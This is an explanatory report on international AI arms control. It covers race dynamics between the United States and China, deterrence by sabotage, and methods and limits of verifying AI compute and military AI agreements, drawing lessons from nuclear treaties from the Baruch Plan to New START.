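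Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would recognise the danger of a rival's superintelligence project in time. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over what looks like harmless activity in a data centre. They think a government might risk war if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but by then an attack might come too late. The critics they cite include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the 2025 article "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

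Visibility is another weak point. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats the threat of sabotage as a possible default, but one whose stability depends on whether each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. A dangerous training run may be harder to recognize than a missile launch because, from outside, it can look much like work on an ordinary commercial model. A government that guessed wrong could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The purpose of cyber sabotage is also ambiguous, since a state could use it to hold back its rival while racing ahead itself.

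The Pentagon's AI strategy and Trump's June memorandum emphasize speed and a lasting lead, so they do not look like the policy of a government that fears sabotage. Even if the threat of sabotage did work, it would apply only to attempts at dominance through the most advanced AI and would not affect targeting software or autonomous drones.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would be unenforceable. But they also want states to demand inspections under threat of sabotage. Their proposal therefore needs some of the same openness as a treaty, and it adds a danger of war if states refuse that openness.

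### Who believes there is a race

Many American leaders see AI development as a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Opinion in the American AI industry has become more divided. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down so safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would need. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

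China's view is harder to establish. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors work for technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. But Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. China aims to lead in AI by 2030, and it may well be competing in military and commercial AI without racing to superintelligence. American officials who treat these as one contest could misjudge what China wants.

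The American public seems more cautious than its government. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with it. But a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll also found concern, with 61 per cent of Americans saying they thought AI posed risks to humanity.

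The pollsters asked only Americans, and they asked about danger rather than rivalry. A voter can want both caution and victory over China. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have grown more afraid of losing control of AI since 2023, citing safety summits and new AI safety institutes. Their examples mostly predate Trump's second term, and his officials have been dismissive of such fears. In the two-state game's terms, Washington currently seems to assume that the shared loss would be small and that its rival will build anyway. Racing is the rational choice under those assumptions.

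### Whether race talk feeds the race

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, American talk of a race could make it feel compelled to start. In the two-state game, if Chinese leaders come to think the chance of American restraint has fallen from 70 to 50 per cent, their best choice changes from restraint to building, although the technology has not changed. The Americans would then see China building and conclude that they had been right about the race.

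No study yet shows how much this has happened with AI. China has pushed to make its own chips in response to American export controls rather than to speeches.

The Cold War offers better evidence that false beliefs about a rival can speed up an arms race. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Soviet leaders had hoped the Americans would give up the race, but the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

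The correction did not end the build-up, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

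## Whether compliance with AI limits could be checked

A government that would prefer mutual restraint may still build AI systems if it doubts that its rival will hold back. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President J.D. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes the remark in arguing for verification, which lets parties check that others comply. Verification could reassure each government that its rival is complying, but inspectors who can detect cheating can usually see other information too.

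### Enough monitoring, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals arm when they could reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

In one model of arms control, one state monitors another that might arm. Monitoring has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned to attack or to choose which weapons to build.

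The payoffs from the simple two-state game illustrate this. Inspections deter a state in the same way as the threat of sabotage. Mutual restraint is worth 3 and cheating is worth 4 − 2t, where t is now the chance of getting caught, so t must be at least 50 per cent. Suppose that inspections also reveal where the inspected state's air defences are, and that the inspecting state could get 2 + 2.5t by breaking the deal and using that information. It will keep the deal only if this payoff is no more than 3, so t cannot exceed 40 per cent. No deal is possible, because every level of monitoring is too weak to deter cheating, too revealing to be safe, or both. If inspections revealed less, and breaking the deal was worth only 2 + 1.5t, any level between 50 and about 67 per cent would work.

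In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could safely accept as much monitoring as its rival wanted. The speed of AI progress therefore raises the amount of monitoring a deal needs but does not by itself rule one out. The difficulty is that inspectors would learn more than whether the state was complying.

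Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The United States could not confirm from outside that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. But the Iraqi office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections of the most sensitive sites even after suspending the programmes, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding something.

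Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies and newspapers could easily spot a ship that took years to build. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. A factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers, so only intrusive inspections would have convinced states that their rivals were complying. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

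Coe and Vaynman estimate that these cases and the Cold War together account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The problem of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that arming. Germany and Japan, for example, later wanted to expand and would probably have rejected strict limits under any system of inspection.

### Which technologies are hard to control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than others. It depends partly on distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. It also depends on integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine something found in every base and factory will learn a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

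They classified 24 weapons technologies from the industrial era onwards. Some changed over time or came in several forms, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970: states reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring | 16 cases, including warships and artillery: states often agreed limits, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
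| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology: states sometimes agreed to close inspection of a narrow range of activities | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". Its one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system of verification.

A technology can move into the dead zone, as satellites did. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what the Soviet ones were for. By the 1970s both superpowers had spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armies and companies had come to depend on satellites. They then failed three times to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons.

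The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe both proposed the theory and classified the technologies. One of the five is motor vehicles, which few governments have ever wanted to ban. The two researchers treat technology as one influence among several.

### Where military AI fits

AI is not among the 24 technologies, because the dataset leaves out anything that only improves other weapons. But Vaynman and Volpe classify computer chips and high-performance computers, which they also excluded, as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and they expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Hickey (2024) reaches a similar view in *The GPT Dilemma* about the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because a model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also help an army sort its wounded. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, considers computing power the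 most promising place to tell civilian from military work, though it would still be difficult.

Some of the main security uses of AI fit the scheme worse than others. Drones are already in the dead zone, and those that can switch between autonomous and operator-approved modes are even harder to classify. Inspectors could recognise a warship's missile-defence gun much more easily, but not which mode its crew would use.

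Decision-support software is probably the hardest kind of military AI to check. It runs on ordinary servers and resembles programs that companies use to combine data and rank options. It is also used in military headquarters and draws on satellites, intercepted calls and informants. An inspector who wanted to know how it chose targets would have to see some of what an army most wants to hide.

Limits on frontier training are more promising, because a treaty could cap the size of a training run whatever the model's purpose. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places frontier training between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological weapon. A large run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and elaborate cooling. But the same data centre may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces,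 all of which have secrets there.

A limit on size also restricts civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, military and civilian. Such a ban would have been easy to check but enormously expensive for their economies.

### Finding the chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to check that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and that the state is not doing any large-scale computing it hasn't declared. They describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

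- security features built into the chips, which could record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The three methods that rely on people are available now. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their government, and few may come forward if it punishes informants severely. The three technical methods could give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers have done much more research and testing.

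The easiest part of checking compliance is finding large data centres, because satellite images can show the buildings and power lines. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a treaty body could track new ones from the factory. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines methods for tracking and inspecting AI chips, covers only specialised AI accelerators and leaves open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

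### Checking a training run

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to work out what it is computing. At a nuclear plant they can measure how enriched the uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and forbidden computations leave no such physical trace.

Power use gives a clue that a large training run is under way, because such a run draws a lot of electricity for a long time. But climate simulations and some financial models do too, and power readings alone cannot tell them apart from training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). As of April 2026, nobody had published figures on how often such a method would raise a false alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses finer measurements of the electrical current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip. A real inspection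 would have to cover thousands of chips, and their owner might be trying to deceive the inspectors.

A stronger check would be to repeat some of the work. The developer would declare its code and data and save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would pick a few stages at random, rerun them on a small computer system that both sides trusted, and see whether the results matched. They would then use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for everything the data centre had done. The accounting would have to be very precise, because an unexplained 3 per cent in a centre with 100,000 chips equals 3,000 chips working full time.

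If governments did not trust such tools, they could give inspectors access to everything their chips were doing. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would be convincing, but people could no longer use the AI models that ran on those chips.

Baker and colleagues hope that confidential methods of analysis can confirm compliance without exposing a company's models or code. If they work, inspectors could check more while learning fewer secrets, which a deal requires, according to the theory. Daley is more doubtful, because even a summary of when chips were busy could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, and better AI would extract more from the same data. A state that feared this would share less, and its rival would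 then become less certain and ask for more, giving the state even more reason to refuse. Daley wants researchers to test how much each method leaks before governments commit to it, and considers it unproven that any method could withstand a hostile state.

### Checking model weights

Inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and later confirm that a company was running the same model it had submitted for testing. But a fingerprint cannot show whether other copies exist. Once someone has copied the weights to another country, closing the original data centre does not remove the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore lists protecting weights from theft among the work that has to start early.

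Inspectors cannot tell from a model's weights what it will do. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently. Research into the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that would convince experts in the same way. A company can also retrain a civilian model for military work at a small fraction of the original cost.

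### Why a drone update is harder to check than a training run

Suppose two states agree that an operator must approve every target, and one secretly removes that step from 5 per cent of its 10,000 drones. Inspectors who could read the software on 100 drones chosen at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, so the number of drones is not the main problem.

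The main problem is that an army could wait until war began to install the forbidden version of a drone's software. The update might be a small file that soldiers could copy in minutes, and the drone would look the same afterwards. By contrast, a training run that uses thousands of chips for weeks gives a rival time to notice it and respond.

Reading a drone's software would also reveal how it recognises targets and copes with jamming, which an enemy could use to defeat it. The army would probably have to disclose more than it would for a check on a training run, and its rival would get weaker assurance of compliance.

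*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting drones with tamper-resistant devices that could confirm which rules their software follows. But the owner could stop the checks at any moment. The paper suggests that the arrangement might still work if both sides wanted it and each could respond when the other stopped the checks. It leaves open whether engineers could turn arms-control promises into rules that a device can check. "Attack only military vehicles" would be much harder to turn into such a rule than "do not fire without a signed command from an operator".

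### Records of human decisions

To verify compliance with a treaty on decision-support software, inspectors would have to check how people use the software. It could keep a tamper-evident log of each target it proposed, how long an officer looked at the target, what other evidence the officer opened and whether the officer rejected the target. If the log showed 400 approvals a day at 20 seconds each and almost no rejections, inspectors would have good reason to doubt that the officer was exercising much judgement.

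The full log would also reveal the army's intelligence sources and targets. A state might agree to release only totals, or to open old records after a war. But an army that knew its approval times would be checked could tell its officers to wait two minutes before clicking "approve". Logs are therefore more useful for investigating a particular strike, or for an army's own supervision, than for proving to a rival that human control is real.

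### How growing compute shortens a pause

Monitoring that works when an agreement begins may not stay good enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it, which both pause work on more capable AI while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it normally learns much of what it knows from the leader, and the leader would no longer be producing anything new to learn from.

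During the pause, both countries keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months, so a secret project moves faster the later it starts. After two years of full compliance, the gap between the countries' models is unchanged, but the trailing country could close it in less than six months.

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer in time, and 1 from an open race. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its programme and both get 1. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is just enough to deter cheating, because the average payoff from cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, the same as from cooperating. The less time a rival has to respond, the faster monitors have to work to keep that chance at 32 per cent, and faster monitoring costs more. At the assumed price, neither country will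 pay for monitors who would find a secret project in less than 18 months on average.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months monitors can take to find it | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. It could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never begin if monitoring cost twice as much. Even at the original cost, cooperation could not begin if the follower had as much compute as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. Gan applies the result to a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year pause by the United States and China. Such a pause would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or some other way to extend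 cooperation.

The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also treats the leader as having lost once the follower passes its frozen models, though in the example the leader would still reach the most advanced stage first after restarting. "Deterred" is a weak standard, because a country that did cheat would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The model includes the cost of running the monitoring but not the secrets it exposes, which are Coe and Vaynman's concern, and including them would probably make cooperation end sooner. The more dependable result is that a pause on AI research becomes harder to police if the stock of chips keeps growing. Negotiators could respond by also limiting new chips or by requiring faster detection each year.

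### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out an example of a very strict agreement, which could last for decades. The institute is an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to make it safe.

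The draft sets its limits by the total number of calculations in a training run:

| Training run or group of chips | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place | Must be in a monitored facility |

The ban's threshold is low compared with the computation used to train existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

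The 16-chip rule fits the upper threshold better than the lower one. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²². Someone with 3,000 hidden chips could reach the upper threshold in about ten days.

Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways for the chips to report their own use.

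The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could make a permitted training run far more capable. This would be much harder to enforce, because a small team could test ideas on a few hidden chips and bring the best one to a larger, monitored facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes reviewing training runs for suspicious new methods and scanning what people ask AI models to do. Companies already scan for other forbidden uses, but they would find it hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the scanning covered everything.

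The United States and China would lead an Executive Council that could later admit other powerful states. Members would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and could use sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project directly. This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, except that a coalition would be enforcing an agreed rule.

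Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist. They also accept that it would give up the American lead, impose large costs on industry, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and perhaps leak secrets through inspections. The last two risks could be serious. Permanent inspectors in every large data centre would be close to the most intrusive monitoring a state could accept, so the agreement would suit only governments that feared superintelligence more than espionage.

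### Agreements with little verification

Some useful agreements have had no inspectors, so critics can reasonably ask whether AI limits need such elaborate verification. The interwar naval treaties, for example, limited the construction of large warships for more than a decade. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that rivals sometimes choose lightly monitored agreements in times of political uncertainty, when they want to secure an informal understanding. Rivals who expect deception instead take a risk on agreements with intensive verification.

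The naval treaties worked without inspections because other countries could see the ships anyway. AI limits would need a similar substitute for inspections. Promises that serve each government's own interests, such as keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons, can work without inspectors. A promise to stop training better models is harder to rely on without them, because a government that secretly broke it might gain a large advantage before anyone noticed.

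Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour when they cannot check what weapons can do. For example, two neighbours could ban all armed drones within 20 kilometres of a disputed border and use radar to watch for violations, without needing to know what software the other's drones carried. But states often detect a violation of such a rule only after the damage has begun, and with a cyberattack they may not know who was responsible.

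### Which limits could be checked

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that states could probably verify many agreements, even if they needed those agreements very soon. Baker and colleagues put more emphasis on the research still to be done. The two views are compatible if governments would accept intrusive inspections until better tools were ready, but few governments have shown any sign of accepting them.

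| Prospects for checking | Limits |
|---|---|
| Possible with present means, though not perfectly | Building very large data centres; sales of new advanced chips; shutting down declared chips; keeping drones out of a border zone |
| Needs unproven tools | The size and content of a training run, without exposing its secrets; whether a data centre that serves customers is also training a model; whether a drone's software still requires an operator's approval |
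| Probably impossible to check reliably | Whether hidden copies of a model exist; whether small teams are doing forbidden research; whether an army will change its drones' software once a war starts; whether an officer really weighed a decision |

How much certainty verification must provide is partly a political choice. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. As Daley points out, neither number came from a technical measurement. Opponents of an AI treaty could always describe another way to cheat, and supporters would have to show that inspectors could catch any violation large enough to matter in time to respond. They have a realistic chance of showing this for large training runs, but much less chance for the drones and targeting software that armies already use.

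## What nuclear arms control shows

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that academics, technology executives and the UN Secretary-General have all compared AI with the atomic bomb. Optimists and pessimists about controlling AI both find support in the history of nuclear arms control, because the boldest plan failed within a year, while several narrower agreements lasted for decades. In 1963, for example, Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a test ban needed, but they still banned most nuclear tests.

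### From Oppenheimer's plan to Baruch's

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. Their leading thinker was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

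Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered a simple ban enforced by inspectors and unanimously rejected it in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. A country making reactor fuel goes through most of the same steps as one making explosives, so inspectors would have to watch nearly everything. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to check individual workers as well as instruments, and they could not look for a factory that used a method they had never heard of.

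The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Governments could keep research and power reactors under licence. Inspection would be much easier, because anyone else who ran an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

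President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to a new UN commission. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about technologies such as AI, describes how Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept the international authority but left much of the mining and refining to private companies. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about punishment, but Baruch insisted on it in his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

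The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a rival plan five days later.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The authority surveys the world's uranium and takes over dangerous plants in stages | Every state bans the bomb |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once the controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Punishment | Swift penalties that no great power can veto | Each state punishes violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto stays |

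The two governments disagreed most seriously about the order of these steps. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would learn where the Soviet Union had its uranium and could then abandon the plan and keep its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. Gromyko's plan instead required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

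The dispute over the veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Wallace and Acheson pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by declaring war, regardless of how the Security Council voted.

### Why Stalin refused

On 31 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposal, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan effectively had no chance of adoption because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

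In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Foreign inspectors might have found its sites and made them easier to attack. He also had reason to distrust the proposed authority, because most UN members sided with the United States. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, one of his scientific advisers, expected any such body to be American in practice.

Soviet cables discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Skobeltsyn warned in October 1946 that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether, and that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies in November. But these bodies would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the centre does not take the cables as evidence that Stalin wanted a deal. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building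 his own bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, another Soviet diplomat privately told Baruch's aide at the time that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies without outside control.

American support was not deep either. Many officials counted on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

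### Whether a deal was possible

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had so many causes that better diplomacy would not have prevented it. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. Coe and Vaynman later described this trade-off in general terms. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where the two countries had equal forces or their leaders worried far more about an arms race. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

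*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who write about AI mostly treat the plan as a warning, though a few want to revive the idea of an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe pay more attention to how people behaved than to the final result because, they caution, the plan is a single case and historians know much less about the Soviet side.

One encouraging finding is that a proposal to hand the world's uranium to an international body, which would normally have sounded absurd, became official American policy because two cities had been destroyed and a terrible war had just ended. But support for it was weak. Baruch's team favoured international control only as long as the United States gave up little, and by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

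Experts made serious mistakes too. Oppenheimer's group relied partly on "denaturing", which meant mixing nuclear fuel with other isotopes to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticized the idea within weeks, and it never worked well enough to rely on. A treaty that depends on tamper-proof chips would run a similar risk, because engineers have not yet perfected them.

Negotiations alone risked helping other countries build a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts those countries needed to judge the plan could shorten a five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. AI companies would face a similar problem if they had to explain their training methods to foreign negotiators.

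The episode is also relevant to the idea of deterring a rival's AI project by sabotage. Between 1945 and 1949, several American generals and prominent journalists wanted to stop the Soviet bomb by force, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for at least threatening war. Truman's government never tried it. The public was tired of war, the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where to aim them. They also thought the Soviet project was years further behind than it was. A government considering sabotage today would have satellites, but it could misjudge a rival laboratory's progress just as badly.

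### The hotline and the partial test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first important agreements on nuclear danger after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba and the two countries came close to war. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev negotiated by letter and telegram, and American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages.

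In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which began working that August. It carried typed messages rather than voice calls, which gave translators time and left a record. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. The US–China channel for AI incidents is meant for messages of this kind. But it might take days to work out who or what was behind an AI-driven cyberattack, whereas both leaders in 1967 already knew what a suspicious flight of warplanes looked like.

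The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. The Western and Soviet negotiators could not agree on inspections, so they banned only nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could already check for without them. Other countries could usually detect these explosions from a distance, for example from radioactive dust that drifted across borders. Underground tests remained legal because it was harder to tell a small one from an earthquake.

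The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Neither superpower wanted that, so they drafted a treaty together while on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

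The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other member gives up the right to build any and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check its civilian nuclear material. In exchange, the members without weapons keep the right to nuclear power and other peaceful uses, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

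About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired the bomb, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested one three years later. With the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, that makes nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is only part of the reason. West Germany and Japan, for instance, also had American protection and so had less need for their own bombs.

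A similar bargain for AI would start from the interest Washington and Beijing probably share in keeping the most dangerous models away from armed groups and unstable governments. But it would require countries to give up much more. A country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but few governments would promise never to build the most capable AI when it might also run their hospitals and factories. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so Beijing would have to restrict firms it is trying to help. And governments such as India's would remember that all five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, the first of them more than 50 years ago, and still have nuclear weapons.

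### Limits that satellites could check

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and both countries had satellites that could photograph missile silos and submarine yards. They could now agree on missile numbers and check them without letting inspectors in.

| Agreement | Signed | Main limits | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Froze land-based launchers at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet, with separate limits for submarines | Expired in 1977 |
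| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, with 100 interceptors per site; one site each from 1974 | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres; the parties destroyed 2,692 | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Expired in 2009 |
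| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Expired in February 2026 |

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide the launchers those satellites were meant to count. But satellites could photograph a silo without showing how many warheads were on the missile inside. The agreement limited launchers, so each country fitted more warheads to each missile and the arsenals kept growing. A limit on the number of AI chips could create the same problem, because laboratories would put more effort into getting better models out of the chips they were allowed.

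The treaty on missile defences limited purely defensive weapons because if one side could block most of the missiles fired at it, the other would build more to get through. By staying vulnerable, each side made building more missiles less useful to both.

Moscow did not accept extensive inspections of its missile sites until 1987, 41 years after Baruch's speech. By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and less military spending. The world's nuclear warheads have since fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000. Much of this reduction came after the Cold War ended, so the treaties were partly a result of better relations as well as a cause of them.

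In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI argues that the SALT agreements show that even bitter rivals can cooperate when their existence is at stake. That is true, but the United States and the Soviet Union took ten years after the Cuban crisis to agree on the first limits on their long-range missiles. AI can change greatly in that time: the models of 2016, ten years ago, could barely hold a conversation.

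### After New START

New START was failing before it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023, though it said it would respect the treaty's limits. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither Russia nor the United States would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a successor.

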